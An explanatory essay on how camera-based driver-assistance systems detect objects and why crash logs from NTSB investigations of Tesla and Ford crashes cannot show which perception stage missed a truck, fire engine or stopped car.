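# Why crash logs cannot explain neural-network perception failures

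## How a camera-based driving system sees, and what the car records of it

A driver-assistance system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car while a human driver must supervise. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and Ford's BlueCruise. These systems depend on cameras, sometimes with radar, and on neural networks, which are software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The perception part of the system turns sensor data into a description of the road and the objects on it. If that description omits an object that is on the road, engineers call the error a missed detection, or false negative.

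After a car using a camera-based driving system hits an object, such as a truck crossing its lane or a fire engine parked in it, investigators read the crash log, meaning any data the car stored about the period before impact. In the United States, the most detailed public analyses of these logs come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. A log usually records the car's speed and whether the system warned the driver or braked, but it seldom shows why the perception system failed to detect the object. To explain why, this section follows one camera image from the lens to the brakes and identifies which data the car saves along the way.

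### From a camera frame to the brakes

The older design splits driving into stages that engineers build and tune separately. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists these stages as sensing, localisation on a map, perception, prediction, planning and control.

An image enters as a grid of numbers that give the colour and brightness of each pixel. Tesla's recent software runs at 36 frames a second, or one every 27.7 milliseconds. A car at 70 mph travels a little under a metre between frames.

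Production networks differ in their details, but *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) describes a sequence that two well-known research detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, largely share. First, a stack of layers called the backbone turns the image's pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that represent visual patterns such as edges, textures and shapes. At this point the detector has not yet located or named any objects.

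Next the detector lays a dense grid of boxes of many sizes and proportions over the feature maps, and treats some or all of them as candidate objects. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Faster R-CNN keeps 1,000 candidates and RetinaNet keeps 163,206. One small network then adjusts the edges of each candidate box to fit whatever is inside. Another gives the box a score for every class the detector has learned (car, truck, person) and for "background", which covers everything else.

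The system then reports a candidate object as a truck only if its score for "truck", *s*, is at least the confidence threshold, *θ*. If *θ* is 0.5, neither a truck that scores 0.49 nor a patch of empty sky that scores 0.01 leaves any trace in the output.

Several surviving boxes often surround the same object, so the detector removes duplicates. It ranks the boxes by score and deletes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a typical limit is 0.5.

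The result is a list of objects for one frame. The system links the detections of each object over time into a track and estimates the object's motion, which is how it tells a stopped car from a slow one. Ford's system classes a vehicle as stationary only if its sensors have never interpreted it as moving.

In cars that also have radar, fusion combines the evidence from both sensors. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E, according to the NTSB's 2026 report on two fatal crashes under BlueCruise, each fused detection carries a confidence level from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking requires a 5. The forward collision warning has no such threshold, and for moving objects radar alone can set it off. The 2014 Tesla Model S that struck a parked fire engine in Culver City, California, had a check comparable to the one for Ford's emergency braking. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between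 a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, its camera and radar had to agree before the car would brake in an emergency. Tesla's robotaxis, which have only cameras, need no such agreement.

The planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the control software converts them into commands for steering, motor and brakes. This stage again uses rules written by people. Above 65 mph, for example, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle, even one the sensors have correctly detected. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because its sensors can misidentify signs, overpasses and bridge abutments as stopped cars, and braking suddenly for a false detection endangers the traffic behind. Emergency braking is a separate function that stays available at those speeds.

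### What "learned" means

Somebody at Ford wrote the 65 mph rule, and an engineer can find it, read it and explain why it is there. The detector has no such written rule for recognizing trucks. Its code runs the same long series of multiplications and additions on every image. The information it uses to tell a truck from the sky is in its weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs. A modern network has millions of weights or more.

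Training sets the weights. For a detector, people first mark the objects in a large collection of images. The training program runs the network on an image and computes an error *L*, which measures how far the network's boxes and scores fall from the human marks. It then moves each weight *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection. Nobody picks the value of an individual weight, and in general no single weight stands for "truck".

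The truck's score came out low because many weights acted together on those particular pixels, and the weights got their values from the training images and the way the program measured error. No one wrote a line of code to make the car ignore this truck, and a person could print out every weight and still have no explanation to put in an accident report. But people do choose the classes, the threshold, the training images and the error measure, and a miss can sometimes be traced to one of those choices.

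### One network in place of the stages

An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a driving path or commands without having to produce a list of objects in between. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual training in two steps. First, the network learns to predict how human drivers steered and controlled their speed. Then reinforcement learning rewards it for outcomes such as wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer driver interventions, often in simulated versions of rare events. Training uses the error in the driving output to adjust every layer back to the pixels, so the network develops whatever internal representation helps it drive, and it doesn't need to be taught object categories such as "truck".

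This makes it harder to say that the system missed a detection, because there may be no object list from which the truck is missing. Whether such a list exists depends on the network. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes methods that leave out perception as an intermediate step from those that learn object detection, depth or future occupancy of the road as auxiliary tasks. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (October 2026) uses "modular end-to-end" for more structured versions, which keep recognisable modules but train them together. An auxiliary object list would help an investigator, but if it is a side output, the steering may not depend on it, and a truck could appear on the list without affecting the car's path.

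Tesla moved to a single network with version 12 of Full Self-Driving in 2024, and Nebot and Berrio Perez report that it replaced thousands of lines of hand-written C++ code. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, defended the choice in an October 2025 conference talk. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, an anonymous set of notes on the talk, gives the network's input as about two billion tokens (small image patches from up to 30 seconds of video, plus map, motion and sound data) and its output as two tokens, the next steering and the next acceleration. The notes also list interpretability among the main difficulties. Rivian is training a network that maps raw sensor data to a trajectory. Nvidia's system for Mercedes-Benz runs an end-to-end network beside a conventional rule-based stack and switches to the rule-based stack when confidence falls. Nebot and Berrio Perez expected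 both systems to reach customers in 2026.

They conclude that end-to-end learning is displacing the staged design. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes Elluswamy as saying that most other companies still keep perception, planning and control separate. Both accounts can be true if the first describes where the industry is heading and the second describes what it mostly runs now, though much of the evidence for either comes from the companies. The cars in the NTSB's Culver City and BlueCruise investigations had staged systems, and their logs at least have a field for a detected vehicle. A recorder built around that field may have less to store in a newer Tesla.

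### What the car stores, and from which point

Four kinds of record can survive a crash. One is the event data recorder (EDR), which saves a short, standardised set of vehicle data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. It records data at the end of the path from the cameras to the car's controls. In the Ford Mach-E, the EDR is part of the airbag control module and is triggered by a sharp change in acceleration. The Mach-E's EDR keeps the last five seconds, with speed and pedals recorded five times a second and steering angle ten times. It also shows whether emergency braking was switched on and whether the car requested it, so an investigator can tell a disabled system from one that found nothing to brake for. Tesla's *Disclaimers*, a page of the current Model 3 manual, describes a similar recorder that covers 30 seconds or less.

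The manufacturer's parameter log, whose contents and format the manufacturer chooses, records data from stages closer to the camera than the event data recorder (EDR) does. The 2015 Model S that drove under a crossing truck near Williston, Florida, in 2016 had no EDR, but it saved speed, steering angle, pedal positions, system states and the distance to any vehicle ahead to a memory card. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) explains that the car logged some of these values at a fixed rate and others only when they changed. Tesla gave investigators data on 53 variables covering 42 hours, and the investigators had to rely on Tesla's software to interpret it.

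Ford's BlueCruise module logs more perception data than that. Five times a second, from two seconds before impact, it stores the fused distance and sideways offset of the vehicle ahead, its type (moving or stationary) and the confidence level. A separate entry shows whether the camera alone had flagged a threat. When the system detects no vehicle within 150 metres, the module records the type as "moving" by default, so "moving, confidence 0" can mean that the system detected no vehicle within that range. After one of the two crashes, in San Antonio, the module held no data about the impact, and Ford suggested that a sudden loss of electrical power was the cause.

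Camera images are the only record from the start of the path, and the saved images are often poor. The BlueCruise module keeps six forward images, one per second, at 120 by 160 pixels. A car at 72 mph travels about 105 feet between images. The driver-monitoring module in the same car keeps a single picture of the driver, with 64 times as many pixels as each image of the road. Investigators recovered images from the Williston car, but these had no timestamps and turned out to show an earlier, unrelated event.

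The last kind of record is data the car uploads to its maker. One Ford programme samples driving data once a second on approved highways, but in San Antonio its data stopped five and a half minutes before the crash. Neither of Ford's two main programmes transmits data on airbag deployment, and Ford learned of that crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

Tesla's uploads can contain much more data. In April 2019 a Model S on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which is hostile but draws on trial transcripts, describes a "collision snapshot" of video, vehicle-network traffic and EDR data that reached Tesla's servers within about three minutes, after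 which the car deleted its own copy. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui of the Washington Post, confirms the outline: Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data, an expert recovered it from a chip in the car, and Tesla later said in court that it had held the data. A jury awarded $243 million in August 2025. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Insurance Journal expected Tesla to appeal (*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

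The table sets these records against the path of the frame.

| Point on the path | Copies in the Ford and Tesla records |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Six small images (Ford); video in the 2019 collision snapshot (Tesla) |
| Features | None in the Ford modules or the 2015 Tesla log |
| Candidate objects and scores below the threshold | None in the Ford modules or the 2015 Tesla log |
| Tracked vehicle ahead | Distance (2015 Tesla log); distance, offset and type (Ford) |
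| Fusion | Confidence level from 0 to 5 (Ford) |
| Warnings and braking requests | Parameter logs of both makers; braking requests also in Ford's EDR |
| Motion of the car | EDR and parameter logs |

The blank stretch runs from the features to the rejected candidates, and that is where a learned detector turns a truck into background.

### The four questions

"Why did it miss the truck?" sounds like one question. It holds four, and each calls for different evidence.

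1. What did the system put out? This covers the objects it reported, its warnings, its braking and its steering. An EDR and a parameter log can usually settle it between them.
2. Which stage lost the object? The detector may never have proposed a box for the truck, or may have scored it too low. Fusion may have found too little agreement, or the planner may have followed a rule to ignore it. An answer needs the perception state, meaning the images, candidate objects, scores, tracks and fusion decisions held by the system at that moment.
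3. What in the scene triggered the loss? Darkness, glare, an odd angle or a pale trailer against a pale sky are all possible. An investigator needs the images, and also some way to test whether the result changes when the suspected cause does.
4. Why did training or design leave that weakness? The evidence here is the training data, the choice of thresholds and the engineers' reasons. The manufacturer has it, and no recorder in a car would capture it.

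The kind of error that appears in a detector's output can mislead about which part of the detector caused it. Miller and colleagues found that when the output seemed to show a badly placed box, the fault was mostly in the part that assigns classes rather than the part that places boxes.

The CarComplaints article *Benavides v. Tesla* quotes the plaintiffs' allegation that, in the Key Largo crash, the car detected both a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe but gave no warning and never engaged its emergency brakes. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Trial* reports that a Tesla representative admitted that automatic emergency braking in 2019 would not activate in a collision at a T-junction. If both statements are right, the vision network detected the Tahoe and the failure came later, at the decision to brake. Tesla's engineers could then have explained the failure as a design limit without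 examining the network. The Williston crash is harder to explain because the log held no sign that the system had identified the truck, and the failure could have occurred at any stage from the backbone onwards.

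## Reading the log of a missed truck and a missed fire engine

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, putting its trailer in the path of a 2015 Tesla Model S. The car, which was on Autopilot at 74 mph, went under the trailer, lost its roof and travelled about 910 feet further. Its driver died. The car's log contains a good deal of data about the car and its driver but almost none about the truck.

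### What the Williston log contained

Besides the 53 variables, Tesla gave the NTSB text entries for 42 kinds of error message, covering the same 42 hours. No commercial tool could read the car's memory, so the investigators depended on Tesla to both retrieve and decode the data.

The log runs up to the crash. It shows that 1 minute 51 seconds before impact, the driver raised the cruise speed to 74 mph and then touched no controls. Demand on the motor fell steadily over the last 9.7 seconds because the road ran downhill. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The collision warning and emergency braking did not activate, although the data suggest that both were switched on.

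The NTSB's only findings from the log about the road ahead concern whether the cruise control detected a lead vehicle, meaning a vehicle in front that it could follow. It detected a lead vehicle seven times during the trip, but none in the last 1 minute 35 seconds.

For at least 84 of the 95 seconds in that entry, the log was correct to show no truck, because the truck was out of sight. At 74 mph a car covers about 3.1 km in 95 seconds, and a crest in the road limited the view of the junction to 1,132 feet (345 m), or 10.4 seconds of driving. A witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began to turn, so the system had less than 10.4 seconds to detect a trailer across its lane.

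The log also lacks some basic facts. Tesla could not supply the car's route, so investigators worked it out from the starting point, the speeds and the turns. The impact appears only as fault codes and system disruptions at 4:36:12.7 p.m. The airbags did not deploy until the car hit a utility pole 8.4 seconds later.

### From a missing record to a missed detection

The NTSB reports that the data contained "no record indicating that the Tesla's automation system identified the truck". The next sentence begins "Because the system did not detect the combination vehicle" and explains why the car did not slow, warn or brake. This moves from the contents of a memory card to a claim about the perception system, which follows only if the system would have logged the truck had it detected it. Neither sentence states that premise.

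A little probability shows how much depends on that premise. Let *p* be the investigator's estimate, before opening the log, that the system detected the truck. Let *q* be the share of such detections that the log would capture. If the log never invents a detection, Bayes's rule gives the chance that the system detected the truck even though no record exists:

P(detected | no record) = (1 − *q*)*p* / [(1 − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p*)]

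For illustration, *p* is set at one half. If the log captures 99 detections in 100, the blank cuts the chance of a detection to about 1%. If it captures half of them, the chance falls only to one in three. If the log has no field for this sort of detection, *q* is zero and the chance stays at one half, so the investigator learns nothing from the blank.

The value of *q* at Williston depends on what "detect" means. If it means that the system accepted the truck as something to warn about or brake for, then *q* was close to 1, because a warning or a braking request changes the system's state and the log stored such changes. The logger was working, since it kept recording other values until the crash. The car's motion also agrees with the log, since a car that had accepted the trailer as a target would have been unlikely to hold its speed.

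"Detect" could also mean that the software drew a candidate box around the trailer, or that it tracked the trailer and judged it irrelevant. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the log had a field for either. A trailer crossing at right angles is not a vehicle to follow, so the system could have tracked it without logging it as the lead vehicle.

The vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), made a narrower claim when it closed its own investigation of the crash. It wrote that the car's data indicated no warning and no automatic braking. This claim concerns the system's output, and the log fully supports it.

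The narrower wording is preferable because a Tesla that had detected the trailer perfectly might have produced the same log. According to the NTSB, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none indicated that its emergency braking up to model year 2016 was designed to brake for a vehicle crossing the car's path. NHTSA described the systems of that period as technology for avoiding rear-end collisions.

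### Tesla's explanation of Williston

Tesla published an explanation in a blog post on 30 June 2016, two days after NHTSA opened its investigation. The post, quoted in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor-trailer against a brightly lit sky". News reports turned this into a claim about a sensor. DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016) said the car's camera had failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky.

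Tesla's account concerns what in the scene triggered the miss. The camera's images would test it directly, but the car's memory held none from the crash. Other evidence collected by the NTSB allows only a partial test. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and the witness said that glare was not a problem, so sun shining into the lens is a poor explanation. Low contrast remains possible, because the side of the trailer that faced the car also faced the sun, and a sunlit white panel against a bright sky may give a camera few edges to find. The evidence is compatible with Tesla's account on this point but doesn't confirm it, because no surviving picture shows what was behind the trailer from the camera's height.

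The account also leaves out the radar. Tesla introduced its second generation of hardware in October 2016, so the Williston car, like the one in Culver City, had first-generation hardware, which included a forward radar as well as a camera. Radar does not depend on colour or daylight. If the camera lost the trailer against the sky, that does not explain why the radar did not prompt a response. The software might have discarded the echo, required the camera to agree, or had no provision for crossing traffic. The log gives no better support to Tesla's claim about the driver, since it shows that he did not brake or steer but not what he saw.

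A blog post from the time, *Man dies while driven by Tesla Autopilot*, said that the camera system came from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, and that it perceived a white truck against a bright sky poorly and was not designed for cross traffic. The second reason fits what the manufacturers told NHTSA, but either one would leave the same log.

It is unclear how much of that camera system was a neural network. The NTSB's report on Culver City lists the sensors and functions of a first-generation Tesla but does not describe how the car's software recognised vehicles. These two crashes are therefore weak evidence about neural networks in particular. They do establish that the gap in the log does not depend on learned software, because a detector made entirely of hand-written rules would have left the same gap if nobody stored its intermediate results.

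### Culver City: the last four seconds

On 22 January 2018, a 2014 Model S on Autopilot ran into the back of a fire engine standing diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. Nobody was hurt. This log is more informative than the one from Williston because it records a detection, though a very late one.

The car had no EDR. According to the NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019), Tesla downloaded the driving data wirelessly and shared them on request, while investigators took the forward camera, the radar unit and the central computer to Washington for analysis. In its final report, the NTSB gave the result for the camera only in a footnote, writing that its data "were not available".

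The log is a good record of the car's movements, and more accurate than the driver's memory. He thought he had set the cruise control to 65 mph and was travelling at about that speed. The log shows that it was set to 80 mph and that the car was moving at 21 mph in heavy traffic.

| Time before impact | Speed of the Tesla | Vehicle or object ahead in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | Rising from 9 to 18 mph | A lead vehicle, 9 to 14 m away |
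| 7 to 4 s | Steady at 21 mph | Another lead vehicle, with the gap closing from 45 to 33 m |
| 4 to 3 s | About 21 mph | The lead vehicle moves out to the right |
| 3 to 0.49 s | Rising from 21 mph | None |
| 0.49 s | About 29 mph | A stationary object; the collision warning sounds |
| 0 s | 30.9 mph | Impact |

The speed at 0.49 seconds is an estimate that assumes steady acceleration. The same assumption gives the Tesla's distance from the fire engine when the lead vehicle moved away. The Tesla went from 9.4 to 13.8 m/s, an average of 11.6 m/s, so it covered about 35 m over three seconds and about 46 m over four. A rough check supports the upper figure, because four seconds before impact the lead vehicle was 33 m ahead, and a large SUV or pickup still had to fit between that point and the fire engine.

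The distance a car needs to stop from speed *v* at a steady deceleration *a* is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

The car had at least 35 m in which to stop. From 21 mph, hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 6 m. According to the NTSB, the cruise control could brake at up to 0.5 g, or 4.9 m/s². At that rate the car would have needed 9 m, so emergency braking was not necessary. If the system had spent a full second at 21 mph confirming the object before it braked, the total would have been about 18 m.

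When the warning came, the car could no longer stop in time. Less than 7 m remained, and a car at that speed needs about 12 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s². Full braking then would still have cut the impact speed from 31 mph to about 20 mph, but the emergency braking did not activate.

The log shows that the response came too late, even allowing for small errors in the figures, but not why. The NTSB writes that the system "was unable to immediately detect the hazard", which repeats the inference made at Williston. The log records when the system reported a stationary object, but not when the camera or radar first picked up evidence of one.

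The NTSB gives two general reasons for such failures. Tesla told investigators that the system may classify a vehicle as a threat late, or not at all, if the vehicle's shape is complex or unusual. The crash was also what engineers call a cut-out scenario, in which the vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals a stationary one, leaving little time to assess it. Both reasons are plausible for a fire engine parked at an angle, but they describe why systems of this type fail in general, and nobody tested either on the camera images from this car.

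### Six explanations for the same log

At least six explanations fit the entries in the Culver City log between the time the lead vehicle left and the warning. All of them also fit the Williston log, which contains no detection.

| Explanation | The fire engine at Culver City | The trailer at Williston |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate object | The camera software proposed no object there until the last half second | It never proposed one |
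| Score under the threshold | It proposed an object, but the shape or angle kept the score too low | The side of the trailer scored too low as a vehicle |
| Radar return filtered out | The radar received an echo, and the software discarded it as a fixed roadside object | The software discarded the echo as a sign or bridge |
| Camera and radar disagreeing | One sensor reported a vehicle, and the system waited for the other | The same |
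| Object placed outside the path | The system placed the fire engine on the left shoulder, where a police car was also parked | The system treated the trailer as traffic that would clear the lane |
| Detection not logged | The system had a track for the fire engine but did not treat it as a target, and the log kept only targets | The same |

Radar is good at measuring how fast an object moves relative to the car. A parked fire engine is a large metal object, but it approaches at exactly the car's own speed, as does every sign, barrier and bridge. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB's report on the two BlueCruise crashes, notes that manufacturers may therefore delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary object that only the radar detects.

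The six can also combine, as when a low camera score makes the camera and radar disagree. But they point to different repairs. A missing candidate or a low score might call for new training images or a different threshold. If the system discarded an echo or required the sensors to agree, it was usually following a rule that an engineer wrote and can change. If it placed the object outside the path, that suggests it misjudged the position of the road or the object. If the log merely left out the detection, the recorder also needs work. An investigator with only this log cannot tell whether the fault was in the part of the system that recognises objects or in the ordinary code that runs after it.

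The rest of the Culver City evidence narrows the possible explanations slightly, but it doesn't eliminate any row of the table. The late warning shows that the system could detect this fire engine at close range. The acceleration shows that the cruise control had not accepted the fire engine as a target before then. There is even less evidence from Williston. A similar collision with a crossing truck happened in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019.

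### Two Fords, one with a fuller record

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary cars at night, one in San Antonio at 74.7 mph and one in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph. Three people died. At those speeds, Ford's 65 mph rule kept the cruise control from slowing for a stationary car, so the open question is why the emergency braking did not act.

In San Antonio, the system had time to detect the stopped Honda. The road gave a clear view of it for about 1,300 feet (400 m), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, and street lamps lit all the lanes. The car ahead had changed lanes to avoid the Honda at least five seconds before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that this was not a cut-out scenario. A short view of the stopped vehicle cannot explain this crash, though it complicates the Culver City case.

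Yet this car's BlueCruise module had stored nothing about the crash. Ford suggested a power loss, but the NTSB pointed out that the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards, and it could not establish why the recording failed. The surviving records, from the airbag and driver-monitoring modules, show that the car never requested emergency braking. The airbag module's record also shows that the driver had not switched that feature off. According to a footnote in the report, the car made no request "because the system did not detect a forward hazard", which is the same inference as in Williston, but based on less data.

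The Philadelphia crash shows how that inference can go wrong. The airbag module in that crash also recorded that emergency braking was enabled and that the car did not request it. But this car's BlueCruise module worked, and the record includes the stationary Hyundai Elantra.

| Time before impact | Speed of the Ford | Lead vehicle in the log | Confidence (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 71.1 mph | Moving, 71 m ahead, 4.65 m to the right | 0 |
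| 1.8 s | 71.0 mph | Moving, 71 m ahead, 5.05 m to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 70.7 to 71.5 mph | No vehicle | 0 |
| 0.4 s | 71.7 mph | Stationary, 15 m ahead, 0.45 m to the left | 0 |
| 0.2 s | 72.0 mph | Stationary, 8 m ahead, 0.75 m to the left | 0 |
| 0 s | 72.3 mph | Stationary, at the point of impact | 0 |

Here the log shows both "braking not requested" and a detected car 15 m ahead. If the Philadelphia module had failed as the one in San Antonio did, the surviving records would have supported the same footnote, and nobody would have known about the detection. The footnote is defensible if "hazard" means an object that the system trusted enough to brake for, since the Elantra's confidence level stayed at 0 and braking required 5. But under that definition, the footnote adds little to the fact that the car did not request braking.

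The entry "no vehicle", which is supposed to mean none within 150 m, needs the same caution. The moving vehicle in the first two samples was most likely a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It was 71 m away at 1.8 seconds, and the NTSB calculates its speed as 48 or 49 mph, slower than the Ford. So it was certainly still within 150 m a fifth of a second later, when the log changes to "no vehicle". Either the system lost the Genesis between two samples, or the entry means only that there was no lead vehicle.

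The NTSB's description of the module favours the latter reading. The Mach-E tracks many objects at once, but the module records only the vehicle ahead in the same lane. During the six samples marked "no vehicle", the Mach-E closed from about 51 m to 19 m behind the Elantra. Those samples show that the system had not selected the Elantra as its lead vehicle, but it may still have been tracking the car.

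The record also begins very late. The NTSB assumes that a car like this can brake at 1 g once the brakes have had 0.2 seconds to build up force. On those figures, stopping from 71 mph takes about 58 m. The Elantra was 64 m away at the first sample, so the log begins about a fifth of a second before the last moment at which full braking would have prevented the crash. There is no record of how the system interpreted the Elantra before then. For the same reason, the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes, or whether its departure created a cut-out scenario for the Ford.

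Even the record of the system's output is incomplete. The system requested a collision warning sometime in the last 0.2 seconds, but the module does not record whether the car gave it. A warning that late could not have helped the driver.

The NTSB gives a tentative explanation for why the Ford did not brake. The camera had not flagged a threat, so the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar. The system may then have treated a signal from the radar alone as too weak for emergency braking, where braking needlessly is more dangerous than giving a false warning. Of the six explanations, this one is disagreement between camera and radar. The Tesla logs held too little information to choose among the six. The choice was possible here because Ford had decided to store two extra items, the confidence level of the fused detection and the camera's own threat flag. The module also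 recorded normal readings for the camera's condition, which counts against a blocked lens.

The log does not explain why the camera reported no threat. One second before impact, the module saved a tiny picture in which investigators could make out a car about 100 feet ahead and what appeared to be a person standing beside it. The camera's threat flag reads "not detected" throughout. That could mean the software proposed no object, scored the Elantra too low, or recognised a car but did not judge it to be a threat.

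Ford told the NTSB in general terms that it would not expect the current generation of camera and radar systems to have enough confidence to brake for a stationary target at night and at high speed. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were likely outside the capabilities of the cars' collision-avoidance systems. It relied on the conditions in standard test protocols and did not examine what these systems can detect at night at highway speed. Such a limit makes the miss unsurprising, but it doesn't show at which stage this car lost the Elantra.

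## Finding which stage of the system lost the object

The Philadelphia log could not show whether the Ford's camera software had proposed no box for the stopped Elantra or had scored one too low. Miller and colleagues developed a procedure for telling such faults apart, which requires the detector's internal data. They tested it on photographs and robot footage, not on car crashes, but crash investigators also need to know which fault made a detector miss an object.

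### Five ways to lose an object

The procedure starts from a true box, a rectangle that a person draws around the object in the image. It compares this box with the detector's candidate boxes, before and after the detector adjusts their edges, and with each candidate's score for every class.

It also needs a rule for when a box counts as being on the object. The rule uses the same measure of overlap by which detectors find duplicate boxes, called intersection over union (IoU). For two boxes *A* and *B*:

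IoU(*A*, *B*) = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*)

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Miller and colleagues treat a box as well placed if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, and they set the confidence threshold at 0.3. They distinguish five ways a detector can lose an object.

| How the detector loses the object | What its internal data contain |
|---|---|
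| No proposal | No candidate box is well placed, before or after adjustment |
| Bad adjustment | A candidate was well placed until the detector moved its edges |
| Background | A well-placed box exists, but no class score reaches the threshold |
| Wrong class | A well-placed box exists, but only an incorrect class reaches the threshold |
| Suppression | A well-placed box has the right class and a high enough score, but the detector deletes it as a duplicate of a worse box |

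Four tests separate them, and for a missed truck they run as follows.

1. Is any adjusted box well placed? If not, go to test 4.
2. Does any of those well-placed boxes reach the threshold for "truck"? If so, the detector had found the truck and then suppressed it.
3. Does any of them reach the threshold for another class? If so, the fault is a wrong class. If not, the detector took the truck for background.
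4. Was any candidate well placed before adjustment? If so, the adjustment spoiled it. If not, there was no proposal.

The order of the tests matters because a detector may place dozens of boxes on or near one truck, and they can fail for different reasons. Adjustment may move one box off the trailer, while another stays in place but scores too low. The tests attribute the miss to whatever stopped the box that got furthest through the system.

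### The same empty log from two different faults

Suppose the true box around a truck runs from pixel (100, 100) to pixel (300, 200). It is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, so it covers 20,000 pixels.

In case A, the detector's best box runs from (110, 105) to (290, 205) and covers 18,000 pixels. The two boxes share a region 180 pixels wide and 95 high, or 17,100 pixels, so

IoU = 17,100 / (20,000 + 18,000 − 17,100) = 17,100 / 20,900 ≈ 0.82

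The box is well placed, but its score for "truck" is 0.22, and no well-placed box reaches 0.30 for any class. The detector therefore classified the truck as background.

In case B, there was no proposal for the truck as a whole. The best box covers only the cab, from (100, 100) to (180, 160). It lies entirely inside the true box, so its IoU is its area divided by the true box's area, 4,800 / 20,000 = 0.24. No other candidate has a higher IoU, before or after adjustment, and nothing in the image scores 0.30.

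The output log is empty in both cases. In case A, lowering the threshold to 0.20 would have put the truck on the list, along with every other patch that scores between 0.20 and 0.30, probably causing more false alarms. In case B, no threshold could have produced a box around the truck, because the detector never generated one.

Some misses in this scheme still leave a detection in the log. Suppose the good box from case A had scored 0.40, and a second box over the left half of the truck, from (110, 105) to (205, 205), had scored 0.55. The second box overlaps the first by 0.53, which is enough for the detector to delete the lower-scoring one as a duplicate. But the second box overlaps the truck by only 0.44, so a benchmark would count the truck as missed, even though a car that reports half a truck in its lane has good reason to brake. A truck that the detector labels as a bus also counts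 as a miss but appears in the log. If the log lists everything the detector reported, an investigator who finds it empty can therefore rule out suppression and wrong class, which leaves the other three faults.

### How often each fault occurs

Miller and colleagues ran the tests on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet using COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. The test images contain 36,335 marked objects. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of them and RetinaNet 32.7%. The misses divided as follows.

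| Fault | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Bad adjustment | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Wrong class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Suppression | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The last three faults come from the classifier, the part of the detector that scores each box for each class. Suppression counts as a classifier fault because the classifier gave the worse box the higher score. Together, the three account for 77.5% of the misses by Faster R-CNN and 94% of those by RetinaNet. The shares differ because Faster R-CNN loses some objects when it narrows its grid of boxes to a short list of candidates, while RetinaNet keeps the whole grid. RetinaNet therefore rarely lacks a candidate, but its classifier has to reject far more empty boxes.

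The detector's outputs alone are a poor guide to these causes. TIDE, an established tool that sorts detection errors without looking inside the detector, put about 40% of the misses in categories that involve a badly placed box, but the step that adjusts boxes caused at most 2.5% of the misses. Roughly half of the misses fell into TIDE's category for objects with no related detection, which mixes cases like A with cases like B.

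An investigator with an empty log cannot use these figures to estimate which stage probably lost a fire engine standing at an angle across a motorway lane, because the mix of errors depends on the images. In these figures, background errors outnumber missing proposals by about three to one in Faster R-CNN and thirteen to one in RetinaNet. In images that a robot recorded while a person turned household objects to unusual angles, wrong-class errors rose by 44 to 55 percentage points and made up more than half of all misses. Miller and colleagues infer that the training images had too few such views. In footage from robots exploring underground, 83% to 95% of the misses were background errors. Photographs taken in poor light gave surprisingly similar miss rates to COCO, but people had chosen those photographs to put on the internet, and they may be easier than what a camera on a moving machine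 records.

The procedure never assigns a fault to the backbone, because the backbone only supplies the feature maps. If it failed to pick out the edge of a pale trailer, the classifier would have little information about the trailer, and the tests would still return "background". Miller and colleagues tried three backbones and found that the mix of faults hardly changed. This suggests that the choice among those three matters little, but it doesn't show that the features were good enough in any particular image. So the tests identify the stage at which the detector lost the object, which may come later than the stage that made the loss likely.

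### What the tests need, and newer networks

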